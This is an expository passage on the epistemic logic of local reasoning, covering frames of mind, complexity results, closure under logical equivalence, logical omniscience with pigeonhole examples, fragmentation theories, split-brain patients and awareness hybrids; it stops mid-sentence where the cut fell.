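The argument for NP gives each belief its own frame, so it needs an unlimited number of frames. *Somebody Knows* (Ågotnes and Wáng 2021) covers the case where an agent can have at most n. The paper is about what at least one member of a group knows. With n members, this notion has the same logic as explicit belief with at most n frames, since each member corresponds to a frame.

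With at most two frames, an agent that believes three formulas must believe two of them in the same frame, and it then believes their conjunction. So the following formula is valid:

(Bφ₁ ∧ Bφ₂ ∧ Bφ₃) ⇒ (B(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ B(φ₁ ∧ φ₃) ∨ B(φ₂ ∧ φ₃))

More generally, an agent with at most n frames that believes n + 1 formulas also believes the conjunction of some two of them. Adding this principle to the axioms for local reasoning gives a complete system for agents with at most n frames.

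This corrects Allen's *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief*, which used a weaker principle. For two frames, Allen's principle requires only that an agent who believes three formulas also believes that at least two of them are true. The agent need not believe the conjunction of any particular two. The politician with three views about taxes, spending and the deficit shows the difference. Exactly two of his claims are true at each world in his model, so he believes that at least two are true. But any two of them are true together at only one world, and each of his frames contains two worlds, so he does not believe the conjunction of any two. His beliefs satisfy Allen's principle, but no agent with only two frames could have them.

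For any fixed limit on the number of frames, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete again. The limit lets formulas refer to particular frames. Suppose an agent has at most two frames, both nonempty, and believes both a and ¬a. One frame then lies inside the truth set of a and the other inside the truth set of ¬a, so B(a ∧ φ) is true exactly when φ is true throughout the first frame. Belief in that frame is closed under conjunction, so it behaves like belief in a Kripke model, and Ågotnes and Wáng use this to encode a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Without a limit, the agent could have many frames inside the truth set of a, and B(a ∧ φ) would not identify a particular one.

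### Adding implicit belief

The textbook's axioms and its NP-completeness result apply only to the language with B but without L. Fagin and Halpern's paper discusses complete axiomatizations and decision procedures for its logics, which contain both operators. The usual axioms for belief are too strong for L because an agent can implicitly believe a contradiction.

Adding L to the language raises the complexity to PSPACE-hard, because any Kripke model can be turned into a local-reasoning structure in which L behaves as ordinary belief. If any worlds are accessible from a state s, together they form the agent's only frame of mind there. If none are, the agent gets two disjoint frames, so L holds for every formula at s, just as belief does in the Kripke model. Formulas that contain L but not B are therefore exactly as hard to test as the corresponding formulas over Kripke models.

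If no further conditions apply to the frames, a complete system for B and L needs only the axioms and rules for B, the Kripke axiom (Lφ ∧ L(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Lψ, and Bφ ⇒ Lφ. These are enough because we can build a model for any formula that is consistent with them and describes an agent's explicit and implicit beliefs at a world. We first choose the agent's doxastic alternatives so that all its implicit beliefs are true at every alternative and each formula it does not implicitly believe is false at one of them. We then build a frame for each explicit belief by taking all the alternatives and adding, for each formula the agent does not explicitly believe, a world where the belief is true and that formula is false. The belief is true throughout its frame, because Bφ ⇒ Lφ makes it true at the alternatives too.

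The intersection of the frames must contain only the alternatives, so no added world may belong to every frame. Giving each frame its own copies of the added worlds ensures this. If there would otherwise be only one frame, adding a second with fresh copies is enough. The copies agree on every formula, like the worlds a and a′ in the coin example, so they change none of the agent's beliefs.

The same construction shows that adding L makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The worlds created at each step only have to satisfy formulas with fewer nested belief operators, so the model is a tree no deeper than the nesting in the original formula. A program can explore this tree one branch at a time, using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

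## Why logically equivalent beliefs cannot come apart

A student may know that x + a = b and not conclude that x = b − a, because he does not know the rule for subtracting equal quantities from both sides. Fagin and colleagues use this example to illustrate agents that store sentences and derive others from them with an incomplete set of rules. The student has one belief that he cannot rewrite, which is different from failing to combine several beliefs. If arithmetic holds at every world, the two equations are true at the same worlds, so the logic of local reasoning cannot represent this student, however many frames of mind he has.

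### The proof

Let φ and ψ be logically equivalent, and suppose Bφ is true at a world s.

1. By the clause for explicit belief, 𝒞(s) contains a frame T that lies inside the truth set of φ.
2. Since φ and ψ are true at the same worlds in every model, they have the same truth set in this one.
3. T therefore lies inside the truth set of ψ.
4. By the clause for explicit belief again, Bψ is true at s.

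Swapping φ and ψ gives the converse, so Bφ ⇔ Bψ is true at every world of every model. The same frame supports both beliefs, so the agent can move from one to the other without changing its frame of mind. The proof makes no assumption about the frames, which may be empty, overlapping or narrow-minded.

On the bus, Ann believes that if it is Monday, the museum is shut. She also believes that if the museum is open, it is not Monday, because both conditionals are true at every world in her second frame, {w1, w3, w4}.

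With several agents, the property extends to beliefs about other agents' beliefs. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then B₂φ and B₂ψ are equivalent too, so anyone who believes one believes the other. A teacher in this logic cannot even suspect that a student believes φ but not ψ. Her suspicion would have to be true at every world in one of her frames, but it is true at no world, so that frame would have to be empty.

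The proof uses only the fact that frames determine which sets of worlds the agent believes at s, and that the agent believes φ exactly when the truth set of φ is one of them. The same holds in any extensional semantics, including Kripke models and neighbourhood lists. Adding or removing frames can change which sets the agent believes, but it cannot make the agent believe only one of two formulas with the same truth set.

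Giving the agent time to reason doesn't solve the problem either. *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) describes an earlier logic in which the agent's list of propositions grows as it thinks. As the logician Mark Jago objected, this agent believes every tautology from the start.

Adding worlds does not separate equivalent formulas, because the new worlds obey the same rules for ¬ and ∧ as the old ones. A logician could block the argument only at this step. Fagin and colleagues say that a purely semantic model cannot avoid closure under logical equivalence, but only if it keeps standard propositional logic. Levesque's situations do not keep it, so his agent can believe one of two equivalent formulas without believing the other, even though his clause for B depends only on which situations support a formula. Belief in local reasoning is closed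 under logical equivalence because it depends only on truth sets and the worlds in those sets are complete and consistent.

### Logical equivalence and shared truth values

What the proof establishes is a rule: if φ ⇔ ψ is valid, then Bφ ⇔ Bψ is valid. It is easy to confuse this rule with the formula

(φ ⇔ ψ) ⇒ (Bφ ⇔ Bψ),

which is not valid. At w1 it is Monday and the museum is shut, so p ⇔ q is true there. But Ann believes p and does not believe q, so the formula is false at w1.

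If the formula were valid, an agent would believe exactly the true formulas. Every true formula has the same truth value as p ∨ ¬p, which the agent always believes, so the agent would believe every true formula. Every false formula has the same truth value as p ∧ ¬p, which no agent with nonempty frames believes, so the agent would believe no false formula.

A more plausible principle is that an agent who believes that φ and ψ are equivalent believes both or neither:

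B(φ ⇔ ψ) ⇒ (Bφ ⇔ Bψ).

In Kripke models, an agent that believes φ and φ ⇔ ψ must also believe ψ, but in local reasoning it need not. Suppose Ann's second frame is {w1, w4}, where she is sure the museum shuts on Mondays and on no other day. She believes p in her first frame and p ⇔ q in her second, but she doesn't believe q in either. An agent can therefore fail to use an equivalence it has learned. If φ ⇔ ψ is a logical truth, however, it holds in every frame, including the one in which the agent believes φ, so the agent believes ψ there too.

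Within a single model, belief is closed under more than logical equivalence, because step 2 of the proof needs only that φ and ψ have the same truth set in that model. Suppose a modeller assumes that the museum shuts on Mondays only, and builds a model with just w1 and w4. Then p and q are both true at w1 and both false at w4, and no choice of frames lets Ann believe one without the other. The modeller meant to record a fact about the museum but has also given Ann perfect knowledge of it. Adding back w2, where p and q differ in truth value, would undo this. If two formulas are logically equivalent, no such world exists.

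### How much omniscience is left

Agents in this logic still believe every tautology and reason perfectly within each frame. Klassen notes that some authors define logical omniscience as believing whatever follows from any single belief, and by that definition these agents are logically omniscient.

The pigeonhole principle provides an example. Eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Expressing this in propositional logic takes 110 letters, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, such as "pigeon 3 sits in hole 7". Eleven clauses state that each pigeon sits in some hole. Another 550 clauses state, for each hole and each of the 55 pairs of pigeons, that the two do not both sit there. *SAT instances of the Pigeon Hole Problem*, a page of test problems for programs that check satisfiability, lists this set of 561 clauses as the largest of five.

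No assignment of truth values satisfies all 561 clauses, so the negation of their conjunction is a tautology. Its truth table has 2¹¹⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³³. The politician believes this tautology both in the frame of mind where he wants a balanced budget and in the one where he doesn't.

One standard way to prove such a formula is resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a letter and the other its negation, and joins everything else in them into a new clause, so p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ r yield q ∨ r. The proof starts from the clauses that express the negation of the tautology and ends when it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

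Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of the pigeonhole formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. The growth is exponential. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, extended the result to larger surpluses of pigeons. With m pigeons and n holes, every resolution proof has at least

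½ · (3/2)^(n²/50m)

lines. Proofs therefore grow exponentially even when there are twice as many pigeons as holes, and the principle is more obviously true. These are results about growth, and the bound is very weak for small numbers. For eleven pigeons and ten holes it comes to less than one line, while for 1,801 pigeons and 1,800 holes it comes to more than a million. An agent in the logic of local reasoning believes every formula in the family outright.

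Now suppose that the pigeons are lessons, the holes are rooms, and a school timetabler has accepted all 561 requirements for the same hour. He cannot hold them all in one nonempty frame. Suppose he holds 560 of them in one frame and the last, that lesson 11 has a room, in another. In the first frame, the other ten lessons fill the ten rooms, so he believes that lesson 11 has no room, a conclusion that a real timetabler might fail to draw.

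The modeller can avoid this by dividing the requirements among three frames. Dropping any one requirement makes the rest satisfiable, so any two frames share a world, and the timetabler never believes both a formula and its negation. This is a fair model of someone who dealt with the requirements on three different days, but not of someone who reads the whole list in one sitting and notices nothing wrong.

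The same limit matters in computer security. Halpern and Pucella (2007) point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that analysts may want to reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number. Let N be the product of two primes. A single propositional formula, whose letters stand for binary digits, can state that two numbers greater than 1, the smaller listed first, multiply to N. Only one pair of numbers fits, so an agent that believes the formula also believes every digit of both factors, as the Sudoku solver believes the whole solution.

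Fagin and colleagues introduce local reasoning with the example of people who believe both φ and ¬ψ without realising that φ and ψ are equivalent. The logic represents the conflict but not the failure to notice the equivalence. Someone who believes φ in one frame of mind and ¬ψ in another also believes ψ in the first and ¬φ in the second. In the logic, he is just like the politician, who holds contradictory views in two frames of mind and fully understands what each view implies.

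### Lorini's criticism

Lorini regards local reasoning as the closest system to his own logic of belief bases, and his main example of a difference between them is that local reasoning closes explicit belief under logical equivalence. He writes that local reasoning does not completely solve the problem of logical omniscience, and he attributes this to its extensional semantics. In his logic, an agent explicitly believes a formula exactly when the formula is in the agent's belief base, and the base can contain p ⇒ q without containing ¬q ⇒ ¬p.

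He repeats the criticism in a longer paper, *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018). There he also translates his logic into the logic of general awareness, whose lists of sentences need not be closed under logical equivalence.

Lorini objects more broadly that extensional semantics is too far removed from the specification of an actual agent. Someone who builds a robot gives it a database of sentences, not a collection of sets of worlds. One could compute a frame from the database by taking the truth set of each stored sentence, but a robot that stores p ⇒ q and a robot that stores ¬q ⇒ ¬p would get the same frame. If one of them can answer a question faster than the other, one can't tell why from the frame.

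His criticism is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the logic is for. Fagin and Halpern introduced frames to explain how people fail to put beliefs together, and the closure does not interfere with that. It is a problem if B is meant to represent what the agent actually holds true, since nobody actively holds true every tautology with 110 letters.

Philosophers call the missing feature hyperintensionality, a term that the logician Max Cresswell introduced in 1975. They classify operators by how finely they distinguish sentences:

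- An extensional operator, such as ¬, depends only on the truth value of the sentence it applies to.
- An intensional operator depends on the worlds where the sentence is true.
- A hyperintensional operator can separate sentences that are true at exactly the same worlds.

Lorini uses "extensional" more broadly than philosophers do, so the belief operator he calls extensional is intensional in their sense. In the philosophers' terms, extensional operators satisfy the formula about equivalence, while intensional operators in general satisfy only the rule. Hyperintensional operators, such as B in the logic of general awareness, satisfy neither.

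### Stalnaker's defence

The example of the student and his equation makes ordinary talk of belief look hyperintensional, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker has long argued that this appearance is misleading. On his view, a belief relates a person to a proposition, and a proposition is just a set of possible worlds.

His main reason is that beliefs matter because of how they guide action. To believe that it is raining is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were raining. If two sentences are true at the same worlds, any action that would succeed if one were true would also succeed if the other were, so believing one is the same as believing the other. It follows that there is only one necessary proposition, the set of all worlds, and that everyone who believes anything believes it.

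People who doubt a theorem must then be in doubt about something else. Stalnaker's answer is that they don't know what the sentence expresses. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* defends this "metalinguistic" solution, which holds that mathematical belief and ignorance are about the relation between mathematical sentences and what they express. That relation is contingent, because people could have used the same words to mean something else.

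Local reasoning can accommodate this by adding one propositional letter. Let S be a difficult tautology, written as a sentence, and let t be "S is true as we use it". The proposition t is not a tautology, because at some worlds people use the symbols in S differently, which makes S false there. If each of an agent's frames contains such a world, she believes the tautology but does not believe t. When she says "I am not sure whether S", she reports that she does not believe t.

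Stalnaker does not treat omniscience as a harmless idealization. In a passage that Klassen quotes from *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), he writes that computation makes no sense as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent, and he doubts that a logic of knowledge that ignored such activities could be much use. His defence therefore has to leave the agent something to compute, and it leaves information about sentences.

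### The defence and the pigeons

A programmer who is given the file of 561 clauses, with the letters numbered from 1 to 110 and no mention of pigeons, cannot tell whether any assignment satisfies them. If she is then told that letter 1 means "pigeon 1 sits in hole 1", and so on, she sees at once that none does. She has learned that the file expresses the claim that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes. It would be odd to say that she has learned something about pigeons, since she already knew that this claim is false. Stalnaker's account handles this case very well.

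The results about proof length also fit, up to a point. Buss and Turán note that the pigeonhole formulas have proofs of polynomial size in several other systems, including extended resolution, which can introduce new letters as abbreviations, and Frege systems, which use the ordinary axioms and rules of logic textbooks. How hard a tautology is to prove depends on both the sentence and the method. A set of worlds contains no information about either, so it makes sense to look for the difficulty in the sentences.

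But the metalinguistic solution no longer keeps the agent ignorant once she knows what the symbols in S mean. Suppose a second programmer knows what each of the 110 letters means and how ¬, ∧ and ∨ work. Let M be the conjunction of these facts. At every world where M is true, S expresses the necessary proposition, so t is true. M ⇒ t is therefore true at every world, and if the programmer believes M in a single frame, she believes t. On this model, knowing what the letters and connectives mean is enough to know every pigeonhole tautology she can write down. Soysal calls this the most pressing problem for the metalinguistic strategy. As long as the model closes beliefs under entailment, it ascribes too much mathematical knowledge, even when that knowledge is about sentences.

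Stalnaker also has a theory that deductive reasoning consists in integrating separate dispositions to act. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a University of Tartu thesis, pairs this with the metalinguistic theory. In terms of frames, the programmer might know what some clauses mean in one frame and what others mean in another, and so never believe M as a whole.

This gives the right verdict but doesn't explain it. With three pigeons and two holes, the formula has only 6 letters and 9 clauses, and she can check all 64 rows of its truth table in an afternoon. She can evidently combine what she knows about the letters and the three rules, and the rules are the same for the large formula. The difference is the number of cases she would have to check. If a modeller gives her one frame for the small formula and many for the large one, the frames only record that she has not finished checking.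 Soysal defends the metalinguistic solution by combining it with a computational model of knowledge and belief.

One can also object that mathematical information is not about sentences. If an English mathematician and a Hungarian one each discover the pigeonhole principle, they learn facts about different sentences, yet they seem to have discovered the same thing. *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information* (Nuffer 2009) develops an objection of this kind from Alonzo Church's argument about translation, and argues that Stalnaker's reply fails. If Nuffer is right, the objection applies to any metalinguistic account of truths that are both necessary and informative.

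Stalnaker's defence is therefore stronger as an account of what beliefs are about than of what people can bring to mind. It gives a good reason to treat "if it is Monday, the museum is shut" and its contrapositive as one belief, but a much weaker reason to credit a person with a belief that she could neither state nor use.

It is still an open question whether a model can account for the second point without storing sentences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar question about standard Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as probabilities and assumes that the agent can instantly access all its information. He would like a model that drops this assumption without supposing that people store information as sentences, but he says it is not obvious that one exists.

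## Whether real beliefs come in frames

Ann has two frames of mind because the modeller assigned them to her. The logic allows any nonempty collection of sets of worlds, whether or not a person stores or uses beliefs that way. Other writers had already proposed that minds are divided in roughly this way, some to design programs and others to explain people.

### Societies of minds and fragments

The computer scientist Jon Doyle presented *A Society of Mind* (1983) two years before Fagin and Halpern presented their logics at the same conference. It describes agents made up of simpler subagents, and Doyle credits the phrase "society of mind" to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Each subagent has its own view of parts of the world, parts of the agent, or both. Subagents can make statements about each other, which may be wrong. Minsky and others had suggested that a person's attitudes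 sometimes change abruptly because a different subagent takes over as "spokesman" and controls speech or movement. Such a change takes little computation because the agent switches viewpoint without changing its stored state.

Fagin and Halpern keep Doyle's idea of a society of subagents but leave out most of its structure. Doyle does not require a subagent's statements to be closed under deduction, whereas the statements true throughout a frame always are, because a frame is a set of worlds. His subagents can also make statements about one another, which frames cannot do because no formula of the logic refers to a particular frame.

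In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis came to the idea through his own mistake about the map of Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. On his account, they were split between two overlapping fragments. One contained the direction of the street, the other contained the direction of the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel. He never believed the conjunction of the three, because no fragment contained it.

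Lewis counts a sentence as true according to his beliefs when it is true according to some one fragment, as in the clause for B. He also concludes that, as in the logic, only inferences from a single premise are sure not to mix fragments. If each fragment is closed under classical logic, as he is inclined to think, he must also have believed that the railroad did not run north-south, since that follows from the other two beliefs. He mentions a stricter alternative, which counts only what is true according to every fragment. He would then still have believed that the street and the railroad were parallel, but he would have had no belief about the direction of either.

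Lewis used fragments to explain how a body of information can be inconsistent without implying everything. Stalnaker used them to explain how someone can know the axioms and rules of a proof system without knowing all its theorems. As Bjerring and Tang (2023) describe Stalnaker's view in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what she does in certain kinds of situation. Each state is consistent and deductively closed, but she may never combine the axioms in one with the rules in the other.

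Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, add failures of recall. Two people try to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other would say at once that "dreamt" ends in MT if someone asked. Elga and Rayo represent this second person with an "access table", which pairs each type of situation with a probability function. In the row for situations where the word is salient, she gives a high probability to the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling, but in the row for her present situation, the probability is low. She should act on whichever row applies.

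This example challenges the clause for B. If a person were confident of whatever some row makes highly probable, the stuck solver would be confident both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it is not. Requiring every row to agree would be no better, since she would then not be confident of the spelling at all. Elga and Rayo therefore ascribe beliefs from the whole table, by asking which beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour as the table does. Frames can avoid the contradiction if the second frame leaves the spelling open. The objection still shows that "true throughout some frame" is a substantive theory of belief, and it suits the politician better than the puzzle solver.

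Philosophers have since applied fragmentation more widely. The announcement of a 2019 workshop, *Fragmentation in Mind and in Reality*, lists delusions, implicit bias and the beliefs people acquire under cognitive overload as examples.

### What picks out a frame

A local-reasoning structure specifies which frames Ann has at a world, but not which one she is in, what puts her there or when she leaves. The explanation that she thought about the date while planning her week is part of the informal story, not the model. With only the operators B and L, no formula can state that she is now in the first frame.

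The access table gives more information because every row has a label, but the labels must be chosen on some principle. Elga and Rayo want them fine enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a systematic description. If every situation had its own row, the table would only list what the person does in each, without explaining any of it.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that the usual appeals to fragments already face a problem, because the term "fragment" does not pick out anything psychological. Elga and Rayo are neutral on whether rows correspond to components of the mind, much as a Bayesian can be neutral on how the brain realises probabilities. That neutrality is reasonable in a theory of rational choice, but it is harder to defend for anyone who uses frames to explain why Ann is on the bus. Any nonempty list of believed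 propositions that is closed under valid implication corresponds to some collection of frames. So if the only evidence for Ann's frames is what she believes and fails to believe, the frames redescribe her failure to believe something without explaining it.

Some philosophers, including Seth Yalcin, index belief to questions. On this view, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal summarise it in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, belief relates an agent, a question and an answer. A question divides the worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. "Is it Monday?" divides Ann's four worlds into {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Her belief that it is Monday selects the first cell.

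This gives a frame a subject matter and also changes the logic. In a local-reasoning structure, Ann believes p in her first frame, so she also believes p ∨ q, "it is Monday or the museum is shut". The truth set of p ∨ q is {w1, w2, w3}, which contains only half of the second cell, so p ∨ q is not an answer to the question whether it is Monday. On the question-based view, she can therefore believe p without having any belief about p ∨ q. Closure under valid implication holds in every local-reasoning structure, but on this view it holds only among answers to the same question.

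Within one question, the agent reasons as well as before. If the Sudoku solver asks what the finished grid looks like, each way of filling it in is a cell of that question, and the rules and clues leave exactly one, so she again has the solution. Kipper and colleagues argue more generally that the question-sensitive approach runs into problems similar to those it avoids.

Möller Kalpak describes Yalcin's analysis as both fragmented and relative to questions, so the two ideas are compatible. A question specifies what a frame is about, but identifying which questions a person treats separately still requires a psychological claim.

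### Split-brain patients

In one group of people, the boundary is anatomical. Surgeons have treated some epilepsy patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading between them. Lokhorst (1996), in *Counting the minds of split-brain patients*, uses the logic of local reasoning to ask how many minds these patients have.

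In a typical experiment, the experimenter shows the patient a picture of an apple in the right half of his visual field and a picture of a banana in the left half. The picture of the apple reaches the left hemisphere, which contains the speech centre, and the picture of the banana reaches the right. When asked what he saw, the patient says an apple and denies having seen a banana. When asked to identify the object with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he picks out the banana and shows no sign of having seen the apple.

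Let p be "an apple was shown" and q be "a banana was shown". Lokhorst describes the patient with

Bp ∧ Bq ∧ ¬B(p ∧ q)

or, more fully, with

B(p ∧ ¬q) ∧ B(¬p ∧ q) ∧ ¬B(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬B(¬p ∧ ¬q).

Here B covers what the patient believes and whatever he could deduce from his beliefs. Lokhorst calls this "implicit" belief, but it differs from Fagin and Halpern's implicit belief, L, which is closed under conjunction, so neither formula could be true of L. Lokhorst needs the broad reading because the patient cannot reach p ∧ q however long he reflects, whereas Ann could reach her missing conclusion in a second.

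No Kripke model satisfies either formula. Kripke belief is closed under conjunction, which rules out the shorter one. If the longer one were true, the patient would believe a contradiction and therefore everything, including p ∧ q.

Two frames are enough to model the patient. Suppose only the apple is shown at world x, only the banana is shown at world y, and the patient's frames are {x} and {y}. He then believes p ∧ ¬q in one frame and ¬p ∧ q in the other. He does not believe in either frame that both were shown, or that neither was. Lokhorst treats each frame as a mind and concludes that the patient has at least two minds, with no reason to suppose more.

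Unlike the philosopher Roland Puccetti, he does not extend this to everyone. Nobody has shown that people with connected hemispheres cannot infer a conjunction from its parts, given enough time, energy and interest. So one mind is enough for them, including Ann, even though she has two frames. A frame counts as a separate mind only if reflection cannot join it to the others.

### The same data with one mind

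Other logicians had weakened closure under conjunction without dividing the agent into frames of mind. Lokhorst adapts the weakly aggregative logic of Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch, in which each alternative is a bundle of one or more worlds. A formula is true at a bundle if it is true at one or more of its worlds, and the agent believes whatever is true at every bundle.

The patient now needs only one bundle, {x, y}, and so only one frame of mind. The apple was shown at x, so he believes p. The banana was shown at y, so he believes q. The two were not shown together at either world, so he does not believe p ∧ q.

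"Aggregation" is the step from several beliefs to belief in their conjunction. This logic keeps a weak form of it. Suppose that no bundle has more than two worlds and that the agent believes three claims. Each claim must then be true at some world in every bundle. With three claims and at most two worlds, some world in each bundle makes two of the claims true. The agent therefore believes that at least two of the three claims are true, but it need not believe the conjunction of any particular two. Allen used the same principle for agents with two frames, but it is too weak for them.

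The politician with views on taxes, spending and the deficit shows the difference. His model has three worlds:

| Claim | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes can stay as they are | true | true | false |
| Spending can stay as it is | true | false | true |
| The deficit will fall | false | true | true |

Let his bundles be the three pairs of worlds. Each claim is false at only one world, so it is true somewhere in every pair, and he believes all three. Taxes and spending both stay as they are only at world 1, which is not in the pair of worlds 2 and 3, so he does not believe this conjunction. Likewise, he does not believe either of the other two conjunctions. Yet he believes that at least two of the claims are true, because that holds at every world.

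Frames can represent the same beliefs, but it takes three of them, so this politician has three minds on the frame account and one on the other.

The two accounts can be translated into each other if there is no limit on the number of frames or the size of the bundles. To turn frames into bundles, we form every bundle that takes one world from each frame. If a formula is true throughout a frame, every bundle contains a world where it is true. If it is not true throughout any frame, we can pick a world from each frame where it is false, and these worlds form a bundle at which the formula is not true. The same method turns bundles into frames. We therefore cannot tell from reports of a patient's beliefs alone whether he has several coherent minds or one incoherent mind.

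Lokhorst's rule is to choose the strongest logic compatible with the data. Two frames always yield bundles of at most two worlds, but bundles of two worlds may need three frames. The two-mind hypothesis therefore rules out more, so he prefers it. He uses a third truth value to reach the same conclusion about imaginary patients for whom it is only half true that they believe both pictures were shown.

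Lokhorst's rule of preferring stronger logics is sound as a research strategy. A patient with three beliefs, no two of which he could combine, would refute the two-mind hypothesis, and Lokhorst finds no such patient. If one turned up, the rule could not decide between three frames and bundles of two worlds, because neither gives a stronger logic than the other. The rule is less convincing as a way of counting minds. Lokhorst offers it against Thomas Nagel, who held that no whole number of minds fits these patients. But the case for two minds rests at least as much on the patient's two hemispheres and their separate ways of responding as on the strength of the logic.

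### A single hard consequence

Frames work well for representing a failure to combine beliefs, as in a patient with a severed corpus callosum. They work less well for the Sudoku solver, who has all the information in one frame and still cannot work out what follows from it.

Schwarz presses this point with the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that lets the opponent mate in two. He says the player took both the rules and the position into account, but if fragmentation explained the mistake, the player would have been ignorant of one or the other in the frame where the decision was made. In *Logical omniscience*, he calls fragmentation promising but crude. People can typically put two or three relevant facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

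Elga and Rayo have the best reply, which starts from the observation that agents should get easy logic right. Someone who understands "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But if a single body of beliefs conforms to every obvious step, it also conforms to every chain of obvious steps, and some chains end in conclusions that nobody sees at once. If the beliefs are divided, each obvious step can hold in some part without all of them holding in the same part.

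The information they divide is about sentences. Like Stalnaker, they admit worlds where people use "and" or "not" differently, so an agent needs information to know that "it is sunny and windy" is true only if "it is sunny" is. In each situation, a competent agent has this kind of information about the sentences she is attending to, and perhaps about no others.

Their example is a bet that Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

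((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W))

The left half is true only if it is sunny, and the right half only if it is windy and not sunny, so the sentence is a contradiction. At first Watson thinks it might well be true. Then he attends to S and ¬W, and learns when their conjunction is true. Next he attends to that conjunction together with S, and learns that the left half is true exactly when S is. He updates every row of his table with each result. After enough steps, every row gives the sentence probability 0, and he turns down the bet. Watson can decide whether to think for another step by weighing the expected gain.

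The reply turns one hard consequence into many small facts about sentences that Watson has not yet put together. This explains well why thinking helps and takes time. It explains less well why he cannot attend to all the parts at once, since the modeller decides which sentences are salient. The model is also still demanding in places. An agent who is attending to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" must give "it is an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52 if her other probabilities are right, and Elga and Rayo accept that many reasonable people would miss this.

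Bjerring and Tang think the problem is more basic. Like the programmer who understood the pigeonhole clauses, an agent who knows some premises and the rules of inference in one fragment knows everything that the rules yield from those premises. Even two premises and the rules for "not" and "if … then" yield extremely complex conclusions. A defender can scatter the premises and rules over so many fragments that the agent never has them together, but then nothing guarantees that the agent draws even the easiest conclusions. The defender can also say that the agent knows only particular instances of the rules. Bjerring and Tang answer that first-year logic students learn the rules in general form without coming to know every theorem.

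Elga and Rayo could answer this, because on their view a belief need not be present in any single row. They use this to describe Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to. There is no world where this is true, so no row can make it probable. He still believed it, because his table as a whole predicts that he would assert it and reason from it. The information that his system led to a contradiction was available to him only when the crucial instance, the one in Russell's letter, was salient. A student's grasp of a general rule could likewise consist in the ability to apply it to whatever sentences are in front of her.

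The logic of local reasoning cannot adopt this answer without giving up its clause for B, which requires the whole rule to hold in a single frame. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that places the limit in how much a thinker can process. The processing approach is closer to what goes wrong in Schwarz's chess game, where the player has all the facts in one place but too many to work through.

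## Ways to let explicit belief separate equivalent sentences

Equivalent sentences have the same truth set, so a model can separate them only if belief depends on more than truth sets. The logic of general awareness already has lists of sentences, and the smallest change is to add such lists to the frames of mind in the logic of local reasoning.

### Frames with awareness sets

Fagin and colleagues mention hybrids of their approaches but do not develop them. The simplest one gives the agent both a collection of frames 𝒞(s) and an awareness set 𝒜(s) at each world, and its clause for explicit belief joins the two old conditions:

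Bφ is true at s when φ is a member of 𝒜(s) and φ is true throughout at least one frame in 𝒞(s).

Suppose Ann has combined her beliefs, so that one of her frames is {w1}, where w1 is the world in which it is Monday and the museum is shut. Her awareness set contains p ∧ q but not q ∧ p. Both formulas are true at w1, but she is aware of only the first, so B(p ∧ q) is true and B(q ∧ p) is false. Explicit belief is therefore no longer closed under logical equivalence. It is not closed under valid implication either, since her awareness set may omit p.

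Closure under valid implication returns in a weaker form. If φ ⇒ ψ is valid, an agent that believes φ and is aware of ψ also believes ψ, because any frame that supports φ also supports ψ. Closure under material implication does not return, even for agents who are aware of the conclusion. Ann on the bus can believe p and p ⇒ q and be aware of q without believing q, because none of her frames supports q.

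For the same reason, closing awareness under subformulas in the hybrid does not make explicit belief closed under material implication, although it does in general awareness.

If the list is unrestricted, the agent's explicit beliefs can be any set of satisfiable propositional sentences. The modeller takes one world for each assignment of truth values, uses the truth set of each sentence in the set as a frame, and puts exactly those sentences on the list. The sentences may contradict one another, as the politician's do. If frames must be nonempty, the only sentences the agent cannot believe are those that are contradictory on their own, so Frege still cannot believe Law V.

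One list for all frames may be too crude. In her first frame, Ann thinks only about the date, and that frame supports p ∨ q. If p ∨ q is on her list, she believes "it is Monday or the museum is shut", although she never thinks about museums in that frame and her second frame does not support the sentence. Giving each frame its own list would avoid this and give each frame something like a subject matter.

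Neither version helps with the Sudoku solver if she is aware of every part of the rules. All her information is in one frame and each of the 81 propositions in the solution is on her list, so she believes them all.

### Noticing an inconsistency

Combining the two devices with time allows a model of how people repair their beliefs. Fagin and colleagues observe that people dislike inconsistencies and tend to remove the ones they become aware of. Writing ○ for "at the next step", they propose the axiom

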